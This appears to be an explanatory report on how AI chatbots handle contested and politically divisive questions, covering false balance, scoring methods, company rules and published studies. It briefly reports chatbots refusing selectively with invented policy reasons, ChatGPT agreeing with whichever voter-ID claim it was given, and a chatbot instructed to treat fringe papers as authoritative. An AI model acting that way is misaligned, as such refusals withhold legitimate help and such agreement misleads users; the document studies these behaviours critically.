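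Economists have argued for decades over whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. In 1994, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage in 1992, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs. In 2000, David Neumark and William Wascher re-examined the case with payroll records and found that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Later studies also conflict, perhaps partly because the effect depends on the size of the increase and on local wages. When the evidence divides experts in this way, a fair answer gives the main findings, explains why they differ and states which side has more support, if either does.

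The public is divided on whether vaccines cause autism, but researchers are not. The claim spread after a 1998 paper about 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. Large studies have found no link, including one from 2019 that covered more than 650,000 Danish children. A fair answer states plainly that vaccines do not cause autism. It can also explain where the claim came from and how researchers tested it, since a worried parent may want to know, but it should present this as the history of a mistake rather than as a second view.

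Other disagreements depend on a definition. Reference works usually give the Nile as the longest river, at about 6,650 km, ahead of the Amazon at about 6,400 km. Some Brazilian researchers put the Amazon first, at nearly 7,000 km. The result depends on which stream counts as the source and where the river meets the sea. The dispute over who made the first flight also depends on a definition. A fair answer can still start with the usual choice, as long as it names the definition that would change it, which often takes only one extra sentence.

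Some questions have different correct answers in different places or at different times. The minimum age for buying alcohol is 21 in every US state and 18 in Britain, and many US states had a lower limit until the 1980s. People who give different ages may be thinking of different countries or years rather than disagreeing. In a fair answer, the chatbot states the place and date it is assuming or asks the user for them. Copilot's statement that NATO had 30 members would have misled fewer readers if it had included the date of the news story it was based on.

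Finally, some questions sound factual but depend on values, such as "Is nuclear power safe?" Researchers can estimate deaths per unit of electricity, and by that measure nuclear power is far safer than coal. Whether it is safe enough also depends on how much weight a person gives to rare disasters and long-lived waste. A fair answer reports the estimates as facts, then explains how different priorities lead to different conclusions, without taking a side.

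Questions are often contested for several reasons at once. Evidence bears on whether minimum wages reduce employment, but whether to raise them also depends on how someone weighs better pay for some workers against lost jobs for others. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most live controversies involve values, partly because people differ over which sources and methods to trust. A parent who distrusts health agencies may learn little from an answer that only cites them, so it helps to explain how the studies were done.

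### The argument for giving several views

The argument for giving several views has three premises:

1. When informed people defend different answers, a reader who sees only one will think the question more settled than it is.
2. Developers can work out which answers are defensible and train a model to give them.
3. Setting out the defensible answers leaves the decision to the reader, whereas choosing one answer, or declining to give any, steers the reader.

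If these are true, a chatbot should set out the defensible answers to a contested question.

The main objection to the first premise is that giving several answers can mislead as badly as giving one. False balance means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals. A 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles about global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to natural causes, although climate scientists overwhelmingly pointed to human activity. A reader of those articles would have thought the question less settled than it was. The objection is decisive for vaccines and autism, where only one view is defensible. For minimum wages, it shows only that an answer has to convey how much support each view has.

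The second premise raises the question of who decides which views are defensible. Deferring to official bodies is one option, but their positions can change for political reasons. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, although large studies still found no link. A model trained to follow that agency would have had to change its answer.

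Another option is to choose views by how many people hold them. Stray and colleagues discuss a method that would include any sufficiently large group with similar opinions. If an answer had room for four views, a group would qualify once it made up a quarter of the population. This seems reasonable for a question about values, where each person's priorities count, but for a question about evidence it would let a popular error qualify.

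The company can also decide which views deserve a place in an answer, with or without public advice. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the company's rules for its models. OpenAI changed some rules where they disagreed, but it still chose whom to ask and what to change. The company has reasons to want less of this power. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Choosing which views to include in an answer is a narrower form of the same power.

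None of these methods works for every kind of question. Specialists' assessments of the evidence suit the minimum-wage question, while public opinion is a better guide to which values an answer should represent. The difficulty of choosing a method is no reason to prefer one-sided answers, because a developer whose model gives a single view still has to choose that view.

The objection to the third premise is that a chatbot could avoid steering anyone by declining to answer. Stray and colleagues accept that refusal may be a valid form of neutrality. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, rejects this and describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo. Declining because a subject is sensitive is different from abstaining because the model lacks the answer. If someone asks whether vaccines cause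 autism, a refusal withholds an answer the model has and may leave a false belief in place.

Refusals are more clearly biased when a model declines for one side but not the other. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives examples from requests for political flyers in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Models sometimes cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the target was Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but the same models wrote the requested criticism of Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning any such policy. The Board could find no sign that these policies existed, and it cautions that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour. These requests were for persuasive writing, but the same unevenness could affect factual answers.

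A test can also score a refusal as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the company used GPT-5 to check its own graders on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

An answer that gives several views still has some influence on the reader. Stray and colleagues point out that a system designed never to persuade would have to hide the facts most likely to change somebody's mind. If one side has better arguments, a fair answer may well move readers towards it. The third premise is therefore more convincing if it means that readers can examine the reasons for themselves than if it means that the answer has no effect on them.

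### Coverage, validity and weight

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give two formulas that show why neither omitting views nor adding more of them is enough to judge an answer:

coverage = defensible views included ÷ all defensible views

validity = defensible views included ÷ all views included

Suppose there are four defensible views about how moderate minimum wage increases affect jobs: they eliminate few or no jobs, they eliminate jobs mainly among young workers, the effect depends on local wages, or employers mostly cut hours rather than jobs. An answer gives the first two and adds that any minimum wage causes mass unemployment, which no serious reading of the evidence supports. Its coverage is 50%, because it includes two of the four defensible views, and its validity is 67%, because two of the three views it gives are defensible.

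| Question | What the answer includes | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wages (four defensible views) | Two defensible views and one indefensible one | 50% | 67% |
| Minimum wages | All four, plus four indefensible ones | 100% | 50% |
| Minimum wages | One defensible view | 25% | 100% |
| Vaccines and autism (one defensible view) | "There is no link" | 100% | 100% |
| Vaccines and autism | "There is no link" and "there is a link" as rival views | 100% | 50% |

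A model can reach full coverage by listing everything anyone has claimed, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity. The vaccine answers show that an answer can be complete with only one view, and adding the other side can make it worse.

Both scores depend on how the tester lists the views. If the tester counted the views about young workers and local wages as one, the list would shrink from four to three, and an answer that gave only the first view would rise from 25% to 33% coverage. The tester also has to match views by meaning, because two answers can express the same view in different words. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, particularly on views the judge may have little information about. They reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that stated both a clear goal and whose opinions defined success. Only four dealt with covering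 a range of views.

Neither formula measures whether an answer weights each view by its support among specialists. If 90% of specialists hold one defensible view and 10% hold another, an answer that gives each view a paragraph of equal length has full coverage and full validity, but many readers will conclude that specialists are evenly split.

A standard way to compare two sets of shares, total variation distance, makes this error visible. It is half the sum of the differences between them:

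TV = ½ Σ |share in the answer − share among specialists|

Wu and Bodhwani use it to compare a model's answers with those of a population, but it can also compare how much space an answer gives each view with how much support that view has.

| Answer | Space given to each view | Coverage | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal paragraphs | 50% and 50% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Majority view only | 100% and 0% | 50% | 0.1 |
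| Proportionate | 90% and 10% | 100% | 0 |

By this measure, the one-sided answer distorts the weight of opinion less than the one that treats both sides equally. It may also be true, if the majority is right, but it leaves out the fact that a tenth of specialists disagree. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar warning about small distances. In their example, a model comes within 0.1 of the human shares while giving no weight to an answer that one person in ten chose. Space is only a rough guide to the impression an answer leaves, because a sentence such as "about nine in ten specialists favour the first view" could correct the impression left by two equal paragraphs.

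### A test of answers with people on both sides

Questions about values may have no expert consensus for judging whether an answer is balanced. Stray and colleagues used readers' approval instead. They first discard any answer if another has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. An answer that scores 0.50 with both sides has no gap, but it is discarded if another scores 0.68 with one side and 0.69 with the other. Under this definition, a refusal that both sides dislike equally is not neutral if a better answer exists.

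Their study, released in May 2026, covered 20 disputed US policy issues, including abortion, gun control and minimum wages. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten Reddit posts into prompts, ranging from neutral to heated. Five models answered every prompt with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers to 200 prompts.

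Each of 7,434 people in the United States stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each issue, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", giving 208,152 ratings in all. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response" across all 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

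| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

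The balanced answer came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. Approval of it on each side was only about 0.06 points lower than for an answer that took that side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on police funding. Grok's default answers were nearly as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. Heated prompts led to lower approval than neutral ones.

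Four of the five models got higher approval from the liberal side by default, but on some issues, such as school vouchers and hate speech, most models did better with conservatives. Most participants held a mix of conservative and liberal positions, which is a good reason to define the sides separately for each issue.

Participants explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments about answers with an average rating of 0.25 or less. These low ratings made up 7% of the total for default answers, 14% for single-side answers and 4% for balanced ones. The table shows how often some of the reasons came up. One comment could include several reasons.

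| Reason for disliking the answer | Default | Single-side | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Ignored the user's perspective or context | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Argued for a position instead of analysing | 24% | 27% | 22% |
| Stated contested claims too confidently | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
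| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Factually wrong | 6% | 4% | 4% |

Nearly half of the participants who disliked a balanced answer called it one-sided, even though every balanced answer had a paragraph for each side. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. Some participants objected to any mention of the other side, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

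Only about 0.4% of ratings came with a complaint of false balance, for balanced answers and other answers alike. The complaint made up a larger share of dislikes for balanced answers (10%, compared with 6% for the others), but fewer people disliked those answers (4%, compared with 7%). On these issues, readers rarely saw adding the other side's case as false balance.

The results do not carry over easily to factual questions. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues such as whether to tax carbon, rather than whether the climate is changing. They expect readers to penalise misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. An answer about vaccines and autism that equally pleased people who believe in a link and people who doubt it would probably have to blur what the studies found. The balanced answers also had a short, fixed format, so some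 of their appeal may have come from brevity rather than balance.

### Company and government rules

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support when answering factual questions. On most moral questions, the assistant should give relevant context without taking a stance, but fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are an exception. Where there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each view and divide its attention according to the views' "level of acceptance and evidential support".

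Some claims are more widely accepted than the evidence warrants, such as the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Allotting space by popular acceptance would give that claim more room than the evidence justifies, which is almost none. The emphasis on scientific support presumably settles this case, as does a separate rule against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

OpenAI also counts selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering the user. In one of its examples, a user asks, "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" An answer that covers only the square's cultural importance and its role in the founding of the People's Republic breaks the rules, even if every statement in it is true, because it leaves out the 1989 massacre.

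Users and developers can override the objectivity rule. For example, a developer may tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the product's users may not know this. Within ChatGPT, OpenAI prohibits third-party customisation that would add biases or omissions likely to stop users forming informed opinions.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the rules, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as "Why do vaccines cause autism?" The notes on these updates mention no change to the objectivity rule.

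Anthropic puts more emphasis on equal treatment. Its *Election safeguards update* says the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. This principle comes from *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which is the final authority on how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The company also wants answers to be accurate and to help people reach their own conclusions. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

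OpenAI's proportionate attention and Anthropic's equal depth could produce much the same answer to a question about values. They could produce different answers to a question about evidence, depending on how a model applies the principle of equality. Equal rigour means holding every claim to the same standard of proof, which the claim that vaccines cause autism fails, but equal depth would produce false balance if it meant giving every claim equal space.

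A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that US federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order's only example of an ideological dogma under that second principle is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is associated mainly with the left.

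Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that the order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which had until 20 November 2025 to issue guidance. The office issued the guidance that December and directed agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

The truth-seeking principle suits the minimum-wage question, where the evidence is mixed, and the neutrality principle suits questions about values. The two principles can conflict when the evidence on a politically divisive question favours one side. Axios noted that political bias in AI has no agreed definition, and that some studies have found that models focused on accuracy can appear biased in such cases. An agency that judged neutrality by how partisan an answer looked could therefore penalise a model for being accurate.

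## How often answers to disputed questions are one-sided

Published rates of one-sided answers range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the system, the questions and what the tester counts. Many studies of balance record only which side an answer favours, how neutral it sounds or what sources it cites. An answer can do well on all three and still leave out a defensible view.

### Debate questions

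*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) put 303 questions to Perplexity, Bing Chat and You.com, which search the web and write an answer with citations. Some were debate questions with charged wording that favoured one side. The study counted an answer as one-sided if it agreed with that wording instead of presenting several perspectives. The three systems gave one-sided answers in 50% to 80% of cases. Perplexity did worst even though it wrote the longest answers, averaging 18.8 statements, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

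*DeepTRACE* (2025) applied a similar measure to "deep research" modes, in which a system runs many searches before writing a long report. GPT-5's version was one-sided on 54.7% of debate questions, YouChat's on 63.1% and Copilot's on 94.8%. The wording was less overconfident than in ordinary AI search, but most of their answers to these questions were still one-sided.

Both studies used charged wording, which makes chatbots more likely to agree, so their rates don't apply to everyday use. The rates also don't measure how many of the omitted views were defensible.

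### Summaries of scientific studies

A summary can make a scientific question look settled by leaving out the limits that researchers placed on their result. For example, a chatbot that summarised Card and Krueger's study of New Jersey restaurants as "minimum wages do not reduce employment" would present one side's evidence as a general law.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarized. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves.

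| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee single out Claude as not differing significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice that of the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. For the full articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones medical experts had written for a journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

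Some of the changes matter more than others. One trial found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people. Llama's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease. In another case, the model only changed the tense, writing that coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat where the abstract had "did not". Peters and Chin-Yee judged each summary against the original text and did not check whether other evidence justified the broader claim, so their percentages measure how often models widened a conclusion, which is more often than they misled anyone. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

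On settled science, by contrast, a chatbot should give only one view. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.1 six basic questions about gravitational waves, such as whether they exist and whether anyone has detected them, in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. Two physicists marked each answer out of ten, and the average was 7.9. The answers followed the mainstream account, and Collins and colleagues say this is because that account dominates the technical writing available online.

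The team then built a custom version of the same chatbot. They gave it ten papers from viXra, a repository for alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Its answers to the same questions averaged 1.4. They described the signals detected by the LIGO observatory as real but not ripples in spacetime. Choosing the papers took about ten hours, and writing the instructions took a few more.

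The study shows that the documents supplied to a model can reverse its answer, even on a settled question, without retraining. It cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because it had only six questions and its two markers were co-authors who had chosen the fringe papers themselves.

### Writing about political issues

The largest studies of political balance use writing tasks. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* by combining 212 political issues with thousands of requests, such as "write a blog about", both taken from real chatbot conversations. In November 2024 they tested eight models with 1,000 requests per issue. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the answers into five classes, from "only pro" (giving only the supporting side) through neutral to "only con".

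Röttger and colleagues report that every model had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its answers on each of those issues fell into one class. Neutral counts as a stance, so this figure is not a rate of one-sidedness. Regrouping their counts for GPT-4o-mini gives a different result.

| What at least half of the answers did | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
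| Gave only one side | 36 | 17% |
| Favoured one side but mentioned the other | 75 | 35% |
| Stayed neutral or balanced | 69 | 33% |
| No class reached half | 32 | 15% |

Some of the 36 issues, such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, aren't contested, and the model wrote most negatively about subjects like these. But it also tended to give only the supporting side on gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide the American public.

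*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Sweden's September 2026 election and tested newer models. The study combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks in three versions: neutral, for and against. Six models produced 148,302 texts in Swedish. The table shows how many of the 107 proposals had a majority of their neutral-version texts in one class.

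| Model | Only the supporting side | Mostly the supporting side | Neutral or balanced | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |

No model mostly opposed any proposal, although the list included both leaving NATO and spending more on defence. This suggests that the texts largely followed the proposal as worded. Bruinsma and colleagues give "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral prompt, but it is plainly a request for one side. Many of the tasks were speeches, press releases and opinion pieces, where readers expect advocacy. The researchers also capped each text at 1,024 tokens and kept those that hit the limit, so some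 may have been cut off before any counterarguments. But GPT received the same prompts under the same limit and usually produced balanced text, so the design alone can't explain the high figures for Grok and DeepSeek.

Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), describes a different result from the same study. To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 (only pro) to −2 (only con) and averaged the scores. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another. But one-sided texts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46, a mild lean against. Of its 77 texts, 11 gave only the case for and 20 gave only the case against, so four in ten left out one side entirely.

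Most research on political bias also measures which way answers lean, rather than whether they present both sides. Röttger and colleagues found that models were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republicans on 17 of 20 issues. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. These findings don't show how often answers are one-sided, because an answer that leans left may still set out the conservative case in full, and one with a slant score of zero may omit it.

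Both writing studies also depend on an AI judge. Röttger and colleagues compared their judge's labels with human labels for 500 answers and found that it almost never confused support with opposition. Most of its mistakes were between "only" and "mostly", so it was weakest at telling whether an answer omitted the other side or mentioned it, which is the distinction that matters most here. Bruinsma and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had not finished checking it against human coders when they released the paper.

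### News and civic questions

The most quoted figure on chatbots and elections comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026), which reported a 90% chance that an answer about the American midterms is materially flawed. Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with 3,136 prompts on news and current affairs. An election answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned towards a party or drew on an unsuitable source, such as foreign state media. Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), so about 54% must have failed only because of their lean or sources. The newsletter Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* nevertheless presented the 90% figure under the line "The tools are wrong 90% of the time". The newsletter's writer discloses that she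 is one of Forum AI's experts.

Almost a quarter of all answers failed the neutrality check, the part of the test closest to measuring one-sidedness. Failures by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left between 5 and 16 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. In one pair of prompts, one stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini engaged with both claims without endorsing either. Grok took the right-wing position both times, and ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it was given.

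AI judges marked these answers, though Forum AI calls them "expert-judged". The company adjusted the judges until they matched its experts' consensus 86% of the time, which leaves room for a large error in a rate this low. Suppose 14% of answers were really biased, and the judges were wrong about 14% of the biased answers and 14% of the neutral ones. They would catch 86% of the biased answers, or 12% of all answers, and wrongly fail 14% of the neutral ones, another 12% of the total. The reported rate would be 24%, and half of the answers marked as biased would actually be neutral. Forum AI also has an interest in the method, since its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* presents expert-trained AI judges as the company's solution to the problem.

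In 2025, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues asked the free versions of eight chatbots for short descriptions of 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, such as caste in India and secularism in France (*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, 2026). Human experts on each region or topic scored the answers from 1 to 5, rating neutrality (the absence of partisan language) separately from balance (fair coverage of the relevant sides).

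The chatbots usually scored higher on neutrality than on balance. Country averages ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 for neutrality and from 3.38 (Peru) to 4.12 (Brazil) for balance. France scored high on neutrality but only 3.50 on balance. When asked about political extremism there, several chatbots concentrated on the far right and said less about the far left, Islamist networks or state overreach. On Romania's health service, chatbots described funding and staff shortages in measured terms but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate public debate.

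These scores can't be converted into a share of one-sided answers, and any one-paragraph description has to leave something out. The ranking of chatbots also differs sharply from the Swedish one. Grok had the highest overall score, 4.59, but balance makes up only a quarter of that score, and describing a topic calls for less argument than writing an opinion piece.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults. One of the three most common was "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate. The latest GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and bias appeared mainly in answers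 to emotionally charged prompts.

OpenAI then applied the same grading to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so most of these responses had little room for political bias. If one response in a thousand dealt with a disputed political question, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the answers to such questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because slanted questions are rare. The test also excluded web search, whereas the 54.7% that *DeepTRACE* reported for GPT-5 came from a mode that depends on it.

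Anthropic's November 2025 test compares how AI models answer opposing political requests. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, and AI models graded the answers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. A pair of answers is even-handed if the model helps both sides equally well, rather than, for example, writing three paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. Axios reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

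A model could pass this test by writing two equally polished, equally one-sided essays. That may be why Grok did well on it but badly in the Swedish study. In that study, Grok also followed more than 90% of explicit instructions to argue for or against a proposal. A model can argue either side on request and still present only one when the user has not asked for a particular side. Anthropic separately measured whether answers acknowledged opposing arguments, which comes closer to testing what they leave out.

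Both companies had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its scores as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The ranking puts two competitors ahead of Claude, so it does not look self-serving. The choice of grader is a more specific concern. When Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5 as the grader, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, so Llama 4's score, the lowest in the ranking, is also the least certain.

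### Questions with only one defensible answer

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026, rewarded chatbots for correcting propaganda, whereas a test that rewarded giving both sides would penalize them for it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

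The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For instance, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, but all six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Presenting the Russian and Ukrainian versions as rival views would have been false balance.

NPR counted a debunking answer as a failure unless it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. That answer might well have received credit in an automated count of perspectives because it included a doubt.

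AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they answered. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the failed answers still gave useful context. The test covered only stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, so a correction was often available.

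### How web search tilts an answer

Even a chatbot trained to be balanced may give a one-sided answer if the web pages it retrieves are one-sided. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites earlier work that found commercial and geographic biases in the sources of AI search engines. In Forum AI's test, over 45% of answers cited at least one commercial source. When asked what liberals think about gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearms retailer. Better answers to the same question relied on polling organisations such as Pew and Gallup.

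Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots. NewsGuard's analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers but have ties to political groups, then asked the chatbots about elections those sites covered. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, one of these sites was the only source mentioned in the text.

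Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These figures add up to exactly 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, which could make the cited sources lean left even if the models had no political bias.

The audit does not show how often ordinary election answers rely on such sites, because the analysts built the prompts around those sites. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the gap between Copilot at 54.2% and Claude at 50% is a single answer. The analysts recorded citations and did not measure whether the answers were one-sided. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that readers need such ratings.

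Publishers can further narrow the range of sources chatbots draw on. Anchor Change notes that several major news organisations have blocked AI companies' software from reading their sites, which leaves chatbots more reliant on outlets that want to be found. State media and partisan networks have a strong incentive to keep their sites open.

When a system retrieves pages that disagree, the model has to decide how much weight to give each one. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) studied this with 238 contentious yes-or-no questions and 2,208 paragraphs from web pages that argued for one answer or the other. The researchers showed models opposing paragraphs and recorded which one the model's answer agreed with. The answers depended most on how closely a page matched the question, and little on features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references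 or a neutral tone. A model could therefore side with a partisan site that answers the exact question over a careful report that addresses it only in passing.

Models have changed a lot since then, and some now include comments on their sources in their answers. In NPR's test, one ChatGPT answer included a warning that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But answers still depend partly on which pages are available. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In NPR's own results, state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have caused these failures, or few reliable outlets may have covered those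 stories.

Developers can instruct a model to report disagreement among its sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt instructing the model to attribute claims to particular documents, hedge where the evidence varies and acknowledge opposing views. This can only help if the search has found more than one side. In the NewsGuard audit, a model could have followed such an instruction and still omitted who owned the site.

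## Whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded

If researchers ask a chatbot each question only once, they record only one of the answers it might have given. It might have answered differently in another language, with another wording or on another day. A model is consistent if its answers stay the same when a change gives it no good reason to answer differently. Researchers have tested seven kinds of change.

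| What changes | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (a paraphrase) | "Who made the first powered flight?" or "Who was first to fly a powered aircraft?" | No |
| Related question | "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" or "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Usually not, but it can |
| Answer format | A yes or no, or an essay | The position should match |
| Framing | "Should we adopt this rule?" or "Should we keep it?" | Only if it matters that the rule is already in force |
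| Language | English or Portuguese | Not on the facts |
| User | A Democrat's account or a Republican's | Not on the facts |
| Day | Sunday or Monday | Only if the facts or the evidence have changed |

### Pairwise agreement

A simple way to measure paraphrase consistency is to compare the answers two at a time and count the pairs that match. If a tester words a question about the first flight in four ways and records whom the chatbot credits each time, there are 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 pairs of answers to compare.

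| Answers to the four wordings | Matching pairs | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrights, Wrights, Wrights, Wrights | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Wrights, Wrights, Wrights, Santos-Dumont | 3 of 6 | 50% |
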